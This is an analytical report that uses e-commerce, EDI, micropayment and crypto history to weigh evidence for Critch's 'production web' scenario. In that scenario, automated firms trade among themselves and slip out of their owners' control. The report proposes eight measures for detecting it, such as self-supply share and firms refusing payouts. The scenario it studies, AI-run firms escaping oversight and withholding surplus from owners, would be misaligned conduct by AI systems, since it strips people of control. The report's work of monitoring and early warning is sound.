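The first official figure for online shopping came from a survey of more than 12,000 randomly selected retailers. E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Releases First National Online Sales Figures* reported sales of $5.3 billion in the fourth quarter of 1999, or 0.64% of all retail sales. Private estimates for the same quarter went as high as $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). The disagreement was partly about what to include. The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Track* (2000) noted that the official count left out airline tickets and brokers' fees.

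Even on the lower figure, online shops were taking in about $58 million a day, enough to match x402's entire recorded total in 22 hours. Online shopping was therefore already a substantial business when its official record began. x402 is better compared with online shopping before 1999, but the official series has no figures for those years.

*E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, in the FRED database, has the Census Bureau's figures up to the first quarter of 2026. The last row of the table comes from the bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

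| Quarter | Online share of retail sales | Change from a year earlier, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1999 | 0.6% | No earlier figure |
| Fourth quarter of 2000 | 1.0% | +0.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2010 | 4.6% | +0.5 |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 11.2% | +1.3 |
| Second quarter of 2020 | 16.3% | +6.0 |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 14.2% | −0.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17.1% | +0.8 |

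E-commerce sales grew by 67.1% in the year to the end of 2000, according to a blog post that reproduced the official announcement (*e-commerce press*, 2001). Growth had slowed to 22% by the end of 2004 (InternetNews, *Gov's E-Commerce Stats Surging*) and to 16.7% by the end of 2019 (Floor Daily, *E-Commerce Sales Rose 2.6% in Q4*, 2020). In 2025 it was between 5% and 6%.

Growth then picked up again, in a market that had looked close to its ceiling. The Census Bureau reported growth of 9.8% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 and 12.2% in the year to the second. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) gives 10.4% for the third quarter. Total retail sales were also growing faster than in 2025, and none of these figures are adjusted for inflation, which may explain part of the change. Still, the growth rate can only fall on a logistic curve with a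 fixed ceiling, so either the ceiling for online shopping has been rising or online shopping never followed the curve closely.

What would an analyst have predicted along the way? Three readings at equal intervals, y₁, y₂ and y₃, are enough to determine a logistic curve, and its ceiling is

L = (y₂²(y₁ + y₃) − 2y₁y₂y₃) ÷ (y₂² − y₁y₃)

The next table applies this formula to the official series at different dates.

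| Readings used | Implied ceiling | First quarter above it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarters of 1999, 2000 and 2001 | 1.3% | Second quarter of 2002 |
| Fourth quarters of 1999, 2004 and 2009 | 5.0% | Fourth quarter of 2011 |
| Fourth quarters of 1999, 2009 and 2019 | 14.2% | Second quarter of 2020 |
| First quarters of 2000, 2013 and 2026 | 22.6% | None so far |

The first three ceilings lasted six months, two years and six months. Using only three readings is crude, and the dot-com crash depressed the figure for 2001. The bureau has since revised the series, so an analyst at the time would have seen slightly different numbers. But the errors are all in the direction Modis describes, and there is no particular reason to trust the latest ceiling more than the earlier ones.

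The pandemic produced the opposite mistake. The online share rose by 4.4 percentage points in a single quarter in 2020, which could have been mistaken for the steep part of an S-curve, but it then fell for most of the next two years. Between the end of 2015 and the end of 2019, the share had risen by 0.95 points a year. At that pace it would have reached 17.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was 16.9%, about what it would have been without the jump. A sudden rise in machine payments, even a genuine one, likewise need not change their long-run level.

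### The larger market behind the shops

In 1999, online shops were a small part of electronic commerce. According to Multichannel Merchant's *Census Bureau Releases First-Ever E-commerce Report*, trade between businesses made up more than 90% of online transactions that year. Most of it used electronic data interchange (EDI), a fixed format that companies had used to exchange orders and invoices automatically since long before the web.

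Wholesalers sold $134 billion of goods electronically in 1999, or 5.3% of their sales, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Electronic Catalog*. Drug wholesalers accounted for 35% of that, and wholesalers of car parts for another 25%. Manufacturers sold far more, about $780 billion in 2000. That total is implied by an archived Census Bureau table, in which a group of miscellaneous manufacturers sold $14.8 billion of goods electronically, 1.9% of the electronic sales of all manufacturers. Online shops, by contrast, would have sold less than $35 billion in a year even if every quarter had matched the Christmas quarter of 2000.

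The growth rates differed just as much. Electronic sales by those miscellaneous manufacturers grew by 7.8% in 2000, while sales at online shops grew by 67%. Electronic trade was large, and most of it was old and growing slowly, but anyone who studied only the shops would have concluded that it was tiny and growing very fast.

This history suggests that x402 may also be a poor guide to machine trade as a whole, since cloud bills and advertising auctions are already thousands of times larger. The business trade of 1999 did not grow out of online shops. If automated firms ever supply one another on a large scale, that trade might likewise develop from existing ordering systems that people don't usually think of as agent commerce.

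Forecasters expected the web to transform trade between firms within a few years. In early 2000, Forrester Research forecast that American companies would do $2.7 trillion of business online in 2004, up from about $400 billion in 2000, with about half of it going through new online marketplaces. Gartner, another research firm, forecast $7.3 trillion worldwide for 2004, about fifty times its estimate for 1999.

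How accurate Forrester's forecast was depends on what counts as an electronic sale. By the Census Bureau's later count, American manufacturers and wholesalers sold roughly $1.8 trillion electronically in 2004, two thirds of what Forrester had forecast. But that count includes EDI, and Forrester must have left most EDI out, because its starting figure was only about half of what manufacturers alone were already selling electronically. Forrester expected nearly sevenfold growth, whereas manufacturers' electronic sales rose by less than a third, to about $1 trillion, so much of the trade counted in 2004 was already electronic when the forecast was made.

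A forecast that agents will handle trillions by 2030 could come true in the same way, just because people started counting automatic reorders, card payments with saved details and advertising auctions as agent transactions.

### Micropayments, exchanges and machine tokens

In the 1990s, several companies tried to build what x402 now offers, a way to make web payments of a few cents or less. The cryptographer David Chaum's company DigiCash issued digital cash and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. CyberCash, which ran the small-payment service CyberCoin, filed for bankruptcy in 2001. The computer maker Digital Equipment built Millicent for payments of a fraction of a cent, but it never spread widely.

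One popular explanation for the failure of micropayments in the 1990s, which the writer Clay Shirky put forward in 2000, was that deciding whether an article is worth two cents takes more effort than two cents is worth. People preferred subscriptions, or free pages with advertising. An agent with a budget removes most of that effort, so the failures are weaker evidence against machine micropayments than they seem. But sellers also preferred subscriptions, because they bring in steady income and need only one bill a month, and those reasons apply equally when the customer is software.

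Demand for small purchases didn't disappear, either. From 2003, Apple sold songs for 99 cents each and kept card fees down by combining several purchases into one charge. Someone who followed only the micropayment companies would have missed these sales, just as someone who follows only x402 could miss agents that pay through an ordinary account.

The marketplaces in Forrester's forecast did badly too. By 2000, investors had funded hundreds of online exchanges where companies in one industry could find suppliers and compare prices. Chemdex, which sold laboratory supplies, lost almost all of its stock market value that year, and its owner decided to close it. General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler founded Covisint in 2000 to handle their large purchases of parts. They sold it off within about four years, and only its service for sending messages and data between carmakers and suppliers lasted.

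Suppliers had little reason to join exchanges whose main purpose was to make them undercut one another. Buyers often needed a particular part from a factory they had already inspected, and many had working EDI links with it. The exchanges are a useful comparison for the claim in *TASRA* that automated companies will prefer one another because their deals close faster, since they offered faster deals between strangers and most companies stayed with the suppliers they knew. An agent might investigate a new supplier more cheaply than a purchasing manager could, but the factory would still need inspecting.

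IOTA, a digital token that its developers promoted for fee-free payments between devices, was an earlier attempt at a machine economy. Its developers imagined cars paying for their own charging and sensors selling their readings. The tokens were worth more than $10 billion in total in December 2017, and a year later they had lost over 90% of that value. Traders had set the 2017 price while very few machines were buying anything, and nearly all crypto tokens fell in 2018. Because speculation drove both the rise and the fall, neither is strong evidence about demand from machines. The October 2025 jump in x402 payments is weak evidence for the same reason, since it came from people creating PING tokens.

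### What the survivors leave out

Suppose that 100 new ways of trading each start with 0.01% of some market, and five of them eventually pass 10%. Their small start doesn't help predict which five will succeed, because the other 95 started at the same size. The early size is equally probable in both groups, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Anyone who studies only the five successes may conclude that starting small is a promising sign. This mistake is called survivorship bias, because people mostly remember and keep data on the cases that survived.

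Research on adoption has the same problem. Bass could test his model only on products that sold well enough to leave a long sales history. A kitchen gadget that sold 200 units before the manufacturer gave up would have left no curve to fit. Such studies are therefore a good guide to how successful products spread, but a poor one to how often new products succeed.

The choice of cases can change the answer completely. A standard rule for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next case succeeds at

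(successes so far + 1) ÷ (cases so far + 2)

| Comparison cases | Successes | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, satellite television, online shopping | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| The same three, plus 1990s micropayments, the exchanges and the machine tokens | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Only micropayments, the exchanges and the machine tokens | 0 of 3 | 20% |

These percentages aren't very reliable, because anyone could add cases until they got the number they wanted. A better method would be to list every payment or trading system launched in, say, 1996, regardless of what became of it, and then count the successes. Of the cases here, 1990s micropayments are the most similar to x402, because they involved the same tiny sums, the same kinds of digital goods and a new form of money that buyers and sellers both had to adopt. Online shopping, by contrast, mostly used ordinary credit cards.

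Measuring individual companies can also give a different picture from measuring the whole market. Pets.com, eToys and the online grocer Webvan all collapsed in 2000 and 2001, while the online share of retail sales continued to rise. Similarly, x402 could fail while agents' purchases grew through cards or bank transfers, and a later protocol's success would not show that x402 had been on the right path.

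Even a reliable estimate would cover only whether machine payments will become common. If they do, most of them could still serve people. Suppose someone gives machine payments a 50% chance of becoming a large market, and a production web a 10% chance of forming if they do. The chance of a production web growing out of such payments is then 5%. Different comparison cases could put the 50% anywhere from 20% to 80%, and so the 5% anywhere from 2% to 8%, but there are no comparison cases for the 10%.

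### Where the comparison with e-commerce fails

Online shopping could spread only as fast as households bought computers, got connections and decided that it was safe to type in a card number, and many waited until a friend had tried it. By contrast, a developer can start ten thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, all with the same habits and no need to see others try it first. The 26 years it took online shopping to go from 0.6% to about 17% are therefore a poor guide to how fast agents could take over purchasing, though companies would still need time to give them budgets, and sellers to make their goods available.

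Copying also makes the number of users a bad measure of adoption. The share of a country's households that shop online cannot pass 100%, but the number of agents or wallets has no such limit. If a company replaced one purchasing agent with a thousand more specialized ones, its count of users would rise a thousandfold even if it bought the same goods.

The early figures for online shopping were also much harder to inflate. The Census Bureau chose the retailers in its survey at random, which no one has yet done with x402 sellers. Some dot-com companies exaggerated their revenue, for example by swapping advertising and recording both sides as sales, but a shop gained nothing by misleading the bureau. The official and private estimates for 1999 differed by less than a factor of two. Revisions to the series are now small. EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows*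 (2026) reports that the bureau raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from $340.2 billion to $341.8 billion, a change of half a percent.

The largest difference is where the demand came from. When someone buys a $15 book online instead of in a shop, a $15 sale moves from the shop to an online seller. The online share of retail could reach 100% without anyone buying anything extra. Online shops only needed to win over customers who already had money and wanted books, clothes and computers.

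E-commerce is a reasonable comparison for an agent that takes over a marketing agency's image purchases, because both move existing demand to a new channel. A production web would have to create demand as it grew. The steel and robot companies could grow only by buying more from each other. Their growth could still follow an S-curve, but its ceiling would depend on the supply of ore, not on how quickly people adopted a new way of paying, so estimating the ceiling would require measuring the ore available.

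Trade over EDI is a closer precedent for automated firms trading with each other. By 2000, computers were handling hundreds of billions of dollars of orders between companies every year, many of them for parts and materials that went into other products. That trade still depended on human customers. Drugs were the largest category in the wholesale figures, and a pharmacy's computer reordered them because patients had collected their prescriptions.

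## Thresholds that would count for or against

A useful threshold for a production web should exclude trade like the pharmacies' automatic reordering, however large that trade grows. Collecting more indicators doesn't guarantee this. Gondauri and Batiashvili argue that no single number captures an agentic economy, so they combine AI investment, robot numbers, data centre electricity, labour forecasts and the share of firms that use AI, which rose in OECD countries from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. But most of these numbers would also rise in an ordinary investment boom, and none shows who supplies whom.

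### Eight measures

In the table, an automated firm is one where no person approves individual deals.

| Measure | Latest value | Would raise belief | Would lower belief | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent volume | $0.19 million to $20.3 million on Base in 280 days; the part with agents on both sides is not measured | $10 billion a year between separately owned agents | Under $100 million in 2030 | A large web has to trade, though so does any boom in automated purchasing |
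| Years of sustained growth | None so far | Independent volume doubles in each of three years running | No doubling over any two years before the end of 2030 | The surges of late 2025 lasted only weeks |
| Distinct payers | 16,892 wallets on Base in a month, owners unknown | 1,000 separately owned agents that both buy and sell | Fewer than 50 at the end of 2030 | Copying a wallet adds no independent firm |
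| Reciprocity | 0.025, with an almost empty core of wallets linked by circular payments | Above 0.2, with a fifth of the value inside the core | Below 0.05 and still no core at the end of 2030 | Money has to come back round if firms supply one another |
| Self-supply share | Not measured | 50%, with a supplier inside the group for every essential input | Below 5% five years after agents can run firms | This is the central claim itself |
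| Spending without human approval | Not measured; likely agents on x402 spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month | 10% of companies' purchases, under limits nobody has reviewed for a year | Below 0.1% at the end of 2030 | Critch's boards lose control by reviewing less |
| Physical inputs bought | One battery charge in a demonstration | $1 billion a year of land, power, metals and machinery sold by automated firms to each other | No regular purchases by the end of 2031 | A network can't rebuild itself out of data |
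| Where the surplus goes | Not measured | Ten unrelated automated firms fail to pay out when their owners demand it | Nearly all such firms pay when asked, up to the end of 2031 | Reinvestment alone doesn't show that owners have lost control |

The latest values come from published measurements. The levels and dates in the next two columns are this report's own proposals, and a reader could reasonably prefer $5 billion to $10 billion in the first row. Choosing exact levels matters less than fixing them before the data arrive, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

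The two volume levels reflect different speeds of growth. All settlements on Base, independent or not, were running at about $7.8 million a year in the summer of 2026. If that rate doubled every year, it would pass $100 million in 2030. If it doubled every four months, it would pass $10 billion around the start of 2030.

The payer row counts owners because wallet counts are misleading. On Base, the 112 busiest wallets made just over half of all payments, but when Ling and colleagues grouped wallets by operator, they found that just three operators made more than half. On Solana, one funder supplied the first money to 57% of the 227,133 payers. Counts from public agent registries are also misleading. Jin and colleagues found 40,591 registered agent identities on Base, more than twice the number of wallets that paid anyone there in a month.

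One published threshold comes close to the self-supply row. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) counts an agent as self-funding when

expected revenue ≥ cost of inference + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

The agent that writes market reports, with costs of $100 a month, would break even if it sold two reports a month for $50 each. Its self-supply share would still be zero, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that the company hosting such an agent could shut it down regardless of its balance. Breaking even is therefore much easier than self-supply, though a group in which most agents failed to break even would need outside money to keep going. Few sellers on Base earn enough through x402 to come close to breaking even, although some may earn money elsewhere.

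### A test on share trading

Computerised share trading is a hard case for this table. Its volume is far above $10 billion a year, and thousands of separately owned programs take part. They buy from and sell to one another, so money flows in both directions, and nobody approves the individual trades. It may well have passed the growth test in its early years too. If the test were simply how many measures had passed their levels, share trading would score four or five out of eight and count as evidence of a machine-run economy, even though the industry has existed for decades and still pays its owners.

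The other three measures prevent this, but only if the analyst defines inputs carefully. Suppose a trading firm buys $10 billion of stock from other trading programs in a year and spends $40 million on computing, market data, exchange fees and staff. If the stock counts as an input, the firm's self-supply share is above 99%. But the firm resells the stock rather than using it up to make something. Its real inputs are what it buys with the $40 million, all of which people and human-run companies supply, so the correct figure is zero. The firm also buys no steel or land from other trading programs, and its profit goes to its owners.

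So high readings on volume, growth, payers, reciprocity and unapproved spending should only slightly raise the estimated probability that a web is forming, unless self-supply is also rising. Suppose each of the five is 1.1 times as likely if a web is forming than if one is not. Together they would multiply the odds by 1.6, raising a 10% probability to 15%. Even that increase is too large, because one wave of purchasing software could cause all five. Now suppose a self-supply share above 50% has a 40% chance of appearing if a web is forming and a 2% chance otherwise. Observing it would raise the probability from 10% to 69%.

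A data centre boom could cross the thresholds in the self-supply and physical input rows if the analyst wrongly counted data centre owners as automated firms. Managers at these companies approve the purchases of land and power, so the companies fall outside the group even though few people work inside the data centres.

Christiano's obedient firms would pass the tests for self-supply and physical inputs and fail only the one in the last row, because they would pay out when their owners asked. This result would mean that a production web had formed but people still controlled it, at least for the time being. It wouldn't be a false alarm in the same way, since such firms could run without people.

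### Seventeen doublings

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so 1% of it is about $1.26 trillion a year. Jin and colleagues counted $21,302 a day on Base, or $7.8 million a year. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂($1.26 trillion ÷ $7.8 million) ≈ log₂(162,000) ≈ 17.3

That would take just under six years if volume doubled every four months, and a little over 17 years if it doubled every year.

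The $21,302 is an unfiltered total, and other starting points give different distances.

| Starting point | Dollars a year | Doublings to 1% of world output | Years, doubling every four months | Years, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on Base except fictitious payments (Ling and colleagues) | $26.4 million | 15.5 | 5.2 | 15.5 |
| All settlements on Base, summer 2026 (Jin and colleagues) | $7.8 million | 17.3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
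| Payments on Base to catalogue services with no known link to the payer (Ling and colleagues) | $245,000 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 22.3 |
| Likely agents (Hodge) | $60,000 to $132,000 | 23.2 to 24.3 | 7.7 to 8.1 | 23 to 24 |

The last row uses Hodge's range of $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That range seems to match his strict test for agents, which about $150,000 of trade met over 16 months. About $1.9 million met his permissive test, and using that figure would put the distance at just under 20 doublings.

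The largest and smallest starting points in the table differ by a factor of more than 400, but at the faster growth rate this changes the arrival date by only three years. The growth rate matters far more than the starting point and is harder to know.

Payments are not currently doubling, so there is no doubling to extrapolate. Over the 280 days in Ling and colleagues' study, payments on Base averaged about $158,000 a day, seven times what Jin and colleagues found for the following summer. Removing the fictitious payments reduces the earlier average to $72,000 a day, still more than three times the summer figure. Jin and colleagues used a shorter list of facilitators, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

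Sustained doubling on this scale is also rare. Online retail sales in the United States have doubled only about six times since the end of 1999. They grew fastest in 2000, by 67%, and 17.3 doublings at that rate would take about 23 years. Spending on AI computing has recently grown by about 144% a year, and the same number of doublings at that rate would take 13 years. Growth from a tiny base can be much faster than either, but the last few doublings would have to win business from industries that are already large.

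World output is also growing, which lengthens the time machine trade would need to reach 1% of it. The IMF expects output of $158.4 trillion in 2031, and if it kept growing at that pace, machine trade that doubled every year would take about 18.5 years instead of 17.3. Payment totals also double-count goods that pass along a chain. If all machine trade were like the earlier example, with $2.40 of payments for a report worth $1, it would need 1.3 more doublings to account for 1% of what the world produces.

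The 1% mark is only a convenient round number. Automated firms could control a country's power supply while producing much less than 1% of world output, or exceed 1% while selling only to people.

### Forecasts for agent payments

The digital-asset company Galaxy published the most precise forecast for 2026. In *26 Crypto, Bitcoin, DeFi, and AI Predictions for 2026* (2025), Galaxy Research predicted that x402 payments would reach 30% of daily transactions on Base and 5% of non-vote transactions on Solana. Non-vote transactions exclude the messages that Solana's computers send each other to agree on the ledger.

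The forecast can be scored roughly even without Base's total traffic. When it came out in December 2025, x402 averaged about 1.4 million payments a day on Base. Galaxy Research treated 30% as a level still to be reached, so Base must have been handling more than 4.6 million transactions a day. The 388,051 daily payments that Jin and colleagues counted are at most 8% of that total. One crypto news outlet reported 8.7 million x402 transfers in the third week of August, which would be less than 27% of Base's traffic at that rate, even if all of them were on Base. Unless Base's other traffic has shrunk a lot, the forecast was still unmet at the end of the summer.

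Solana looks further from 5%. Ling and colleagues put x402 payments there at no more than about 177,000 a day. For those to make up at least 5% of non-vote transactions, the network could have handled no more than 41 such transactions a second, and Solana's designers built it for thousands.

Even if the forecast had come true, it would have been poor evidence, because it counts transactions regardless of who makes them. If the three wallets that paid themselves in November 2025 had done the same in 2026, they could have made the Base forecast come true without any agent buying anything. The share on Base could also fall while agent trade grew, if agents moved to newer payment networks such as Tempo, which settles many payments together. Galaxy Research expected rapid growth on those networks too.

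Galaxy Research's record gives some idea of how far to trust its numbers. By its own strict scoring, 7 of its 23 predictions for 2025 came true. It predicted that the supply of stablecoins would double that year, but the supply grew by about half.

An analyst in The Block's *2026 Predictions* expected that "Agent-to-Agent transactions" would standardise on x402 and become a notable portion of activity on blockchains worldwide. This is closer to the production web because it puts agents on both sides of the transaction. The prediction about activity can't be scored, because it gives no figure for "notable" and no one has measured how many x402 transactions have an agent at each end. The prediction about standardisation has more support, since Hodge found x402 to be the most widely adopted of four agent-payment standards.

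A forecast relevant to the production web would have to specify the composition of trade as well as its amount. One example is that by the end of 2029, at least 100 separately owned automated firms will buy a fifth of their inputs from one another. Neither share trading nor trade among three wallets could fulfill that forecast, because it requires purchases of inputs by at least 100 firms.

### What today's small niche is worth

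Machine payments are tiny, and it is tempting to take this as good evidence that no production web is on its way. Suppose that agent trade has a 95% chance of being tiny in 2026 if a web will form one day, and a 99% chance if none ever will. For someone who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9:

odds after = (1 ÷ 9) × (0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.107, or a chance of 9.6%

The belief barely moves because both hypotheses predicted the same thing.

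The small size of the public niche is stronger evidence against a web of machine trade due soon than against one due later. If machine trade were going to reach 1% of world output in three years by doubling every four months, it would already be about $2.5 billion a year, with nine doublings left. Settlements on Base run at about one three-hundredth of that. Suppose half of such webs would use banks or private ledgers, where this count would miss them, and a tenth of the others would still look tiny now. The chance of seeing a tiny public niche would then be 55% even if a web were that close. Someone who gave this fast version a 10% chance should lower it to about 5.8%, most of which comes from the possibility that the trade is hidden from this count.

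With the same numbers, trade that was not tiny would have changed the belief much more, raising it from 10% to 36%, because that result had a 5% chance if a web were coming and a 1% chance if not. This possibility made looking worthwhile, even though the most likely result would barely change the belief.

### What would count strongly against a web

A lack of trade between agents is informative only once agents can run firms, payment is cheap, and the law allows the trade. If all three conditions held for five years and automated firms still bought less than 5% of their inputs from one another, that would count strongly against the scenario.

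Payment is already close to meeting its condition. Jin and colleagues cite a standard American card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the card fee on a payment of 5.5 cents, the average they found on Base, would be more than five times the payment. Ling and colleagues estimate x402's network fee at about a tenth of a cent per payment, lower than their estimate before they switched from sampling a single day to sampling month by month. Payment fees were never the obstacle to buying steel or land, because a bank transfer fee is trivial on a $1 million order.

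Both sides need to agree in advance on what counts as a capable agent, or defenders of the scenario can always reply that agents aren't good enough yet. A fair threshold might be that agents at ten unrelated companies each buy physical inputs and keep their company solvent for a year without a rescue. No published trial comes close to that. The two sides also need a legal threshold, such as a large economy where courts hold companies to the contracts their agents make and no rule requires a person to sign.

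Developers' problem reports suggest that weak security is holding companies back more than payment settlement is. Jin and colleagues sorted 377 problems from public software projects for agents that use blockchains. Only 9 concerned payment settlement, while 118 concerned missing security controls, such as a tool that lets an agent run any command on a computer. Developers report what annoys them, which may differ from what worries a purchasing manager. Still, a company that read those reports would have good reason to keep its agents' budgets small. While budgets stay small, low self-supply would be only weak evidence against the scenario.

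The five-year period is based on Binder's simple model of an automated sector, which makes 95% of its own new capital after five years, whatever its size. A real group would be slower because Binder assumes full automation from the start, but 5% is a very low threshold by comparison. If a group had a 75% chance of passing it within five years under the web hypothesis, and a 10% chance otherwise, not passing would multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 0.25/0.90 and lower a 10% belief in it to 3%. If the group still hadn't passed after ten years, and the chances for that period were 90% and 15%, the same 10% belief would fall to 1.3%.

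This only works if somebody measures self-supply. Five years without data would not change how likely the scenario seems. Someone who thinks big firms change slowly and can stay inefficient for decades could reply that they would expect low self-supply for much longer, even if a web eventually formed. But such slow change weakens the competitive pressure that drives Critch's story, so anyone who defends the scenario this way gives up a good part of its mechanism.

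### Whether the signs would come too late

A serious objection to any such table is that its strongest signs might appear too late for people to do much about them. The clearest evidence in this one, firms refusing to pay their owners, would appear only after the owners had lost control.

The arithmetic of doubling supports the objection. If machine trade reached 1% of world output by doubling every four months, it would have been worth about $158 billion a year one year earlier, $20 billion two years earlier and $2.5 billion three years earlier. Even $158 billion is less than half of Google's current annual revenue outside its cloud business. Official statistics would also lag badly. If a statistical office published each year's total nine months after the year ended, trade on publication day would be running at about 11 times the published figure.

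The composition of trade can shift long before its scale does. Suppose fifty automated firms each buy $10 million of inputs a year, and the share they buy from one another rises from 10% to 30% and then to 50% while their total purchases stay at $500 million. That total is 0.0004% of world output, too small to show up in national statistics, but anyone with the firms' accounts would clearly see the shift. The group would still be 11 doublings away from 1% of world output, or almost four years at the fast pace. Someone who waited for volume to reach 0.1% of world output would have a little over one year.

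The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone has the accounts. The three most informative rows in the table have no regular data, and two of them have no figure at all. If the group merged into one company, only that company's own records could show the self-supply share. Even with good data, the warning could be short, because in Binder's model the self-made share of new capital passes 50% after 14 months.

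Low thresholds also bring false alarms. If regulators watched 1,000 groups of automated firms and 1% of them passed the self-supply level for innocent reasons, they would have ten false alarms and perhaps no web. Alarms this unreliable could justify an audit but not closing factories, because how sure someone needs to be depends on what they plan to do. If an inquiry costs a thousandth of the harm it could prevent, a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing that harm is enough to justify it. Asking the 1,300 or so busier sellers on Base what they buy and from whom would cost very little, and could begin without stronger evidence than there is today.

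In Critch's version 1c, governments demand detailed reports and still can't shut the companies down, which suggests that better data alone wouldn't solve the problem. Early warning helps only if somebody can still act on it, and competition discourages each country from acting first. Agreeing on a response in advance might make acting easier, since a rule that takes effect at 50% self-supply restricts nobody while the true figure is close to zero.
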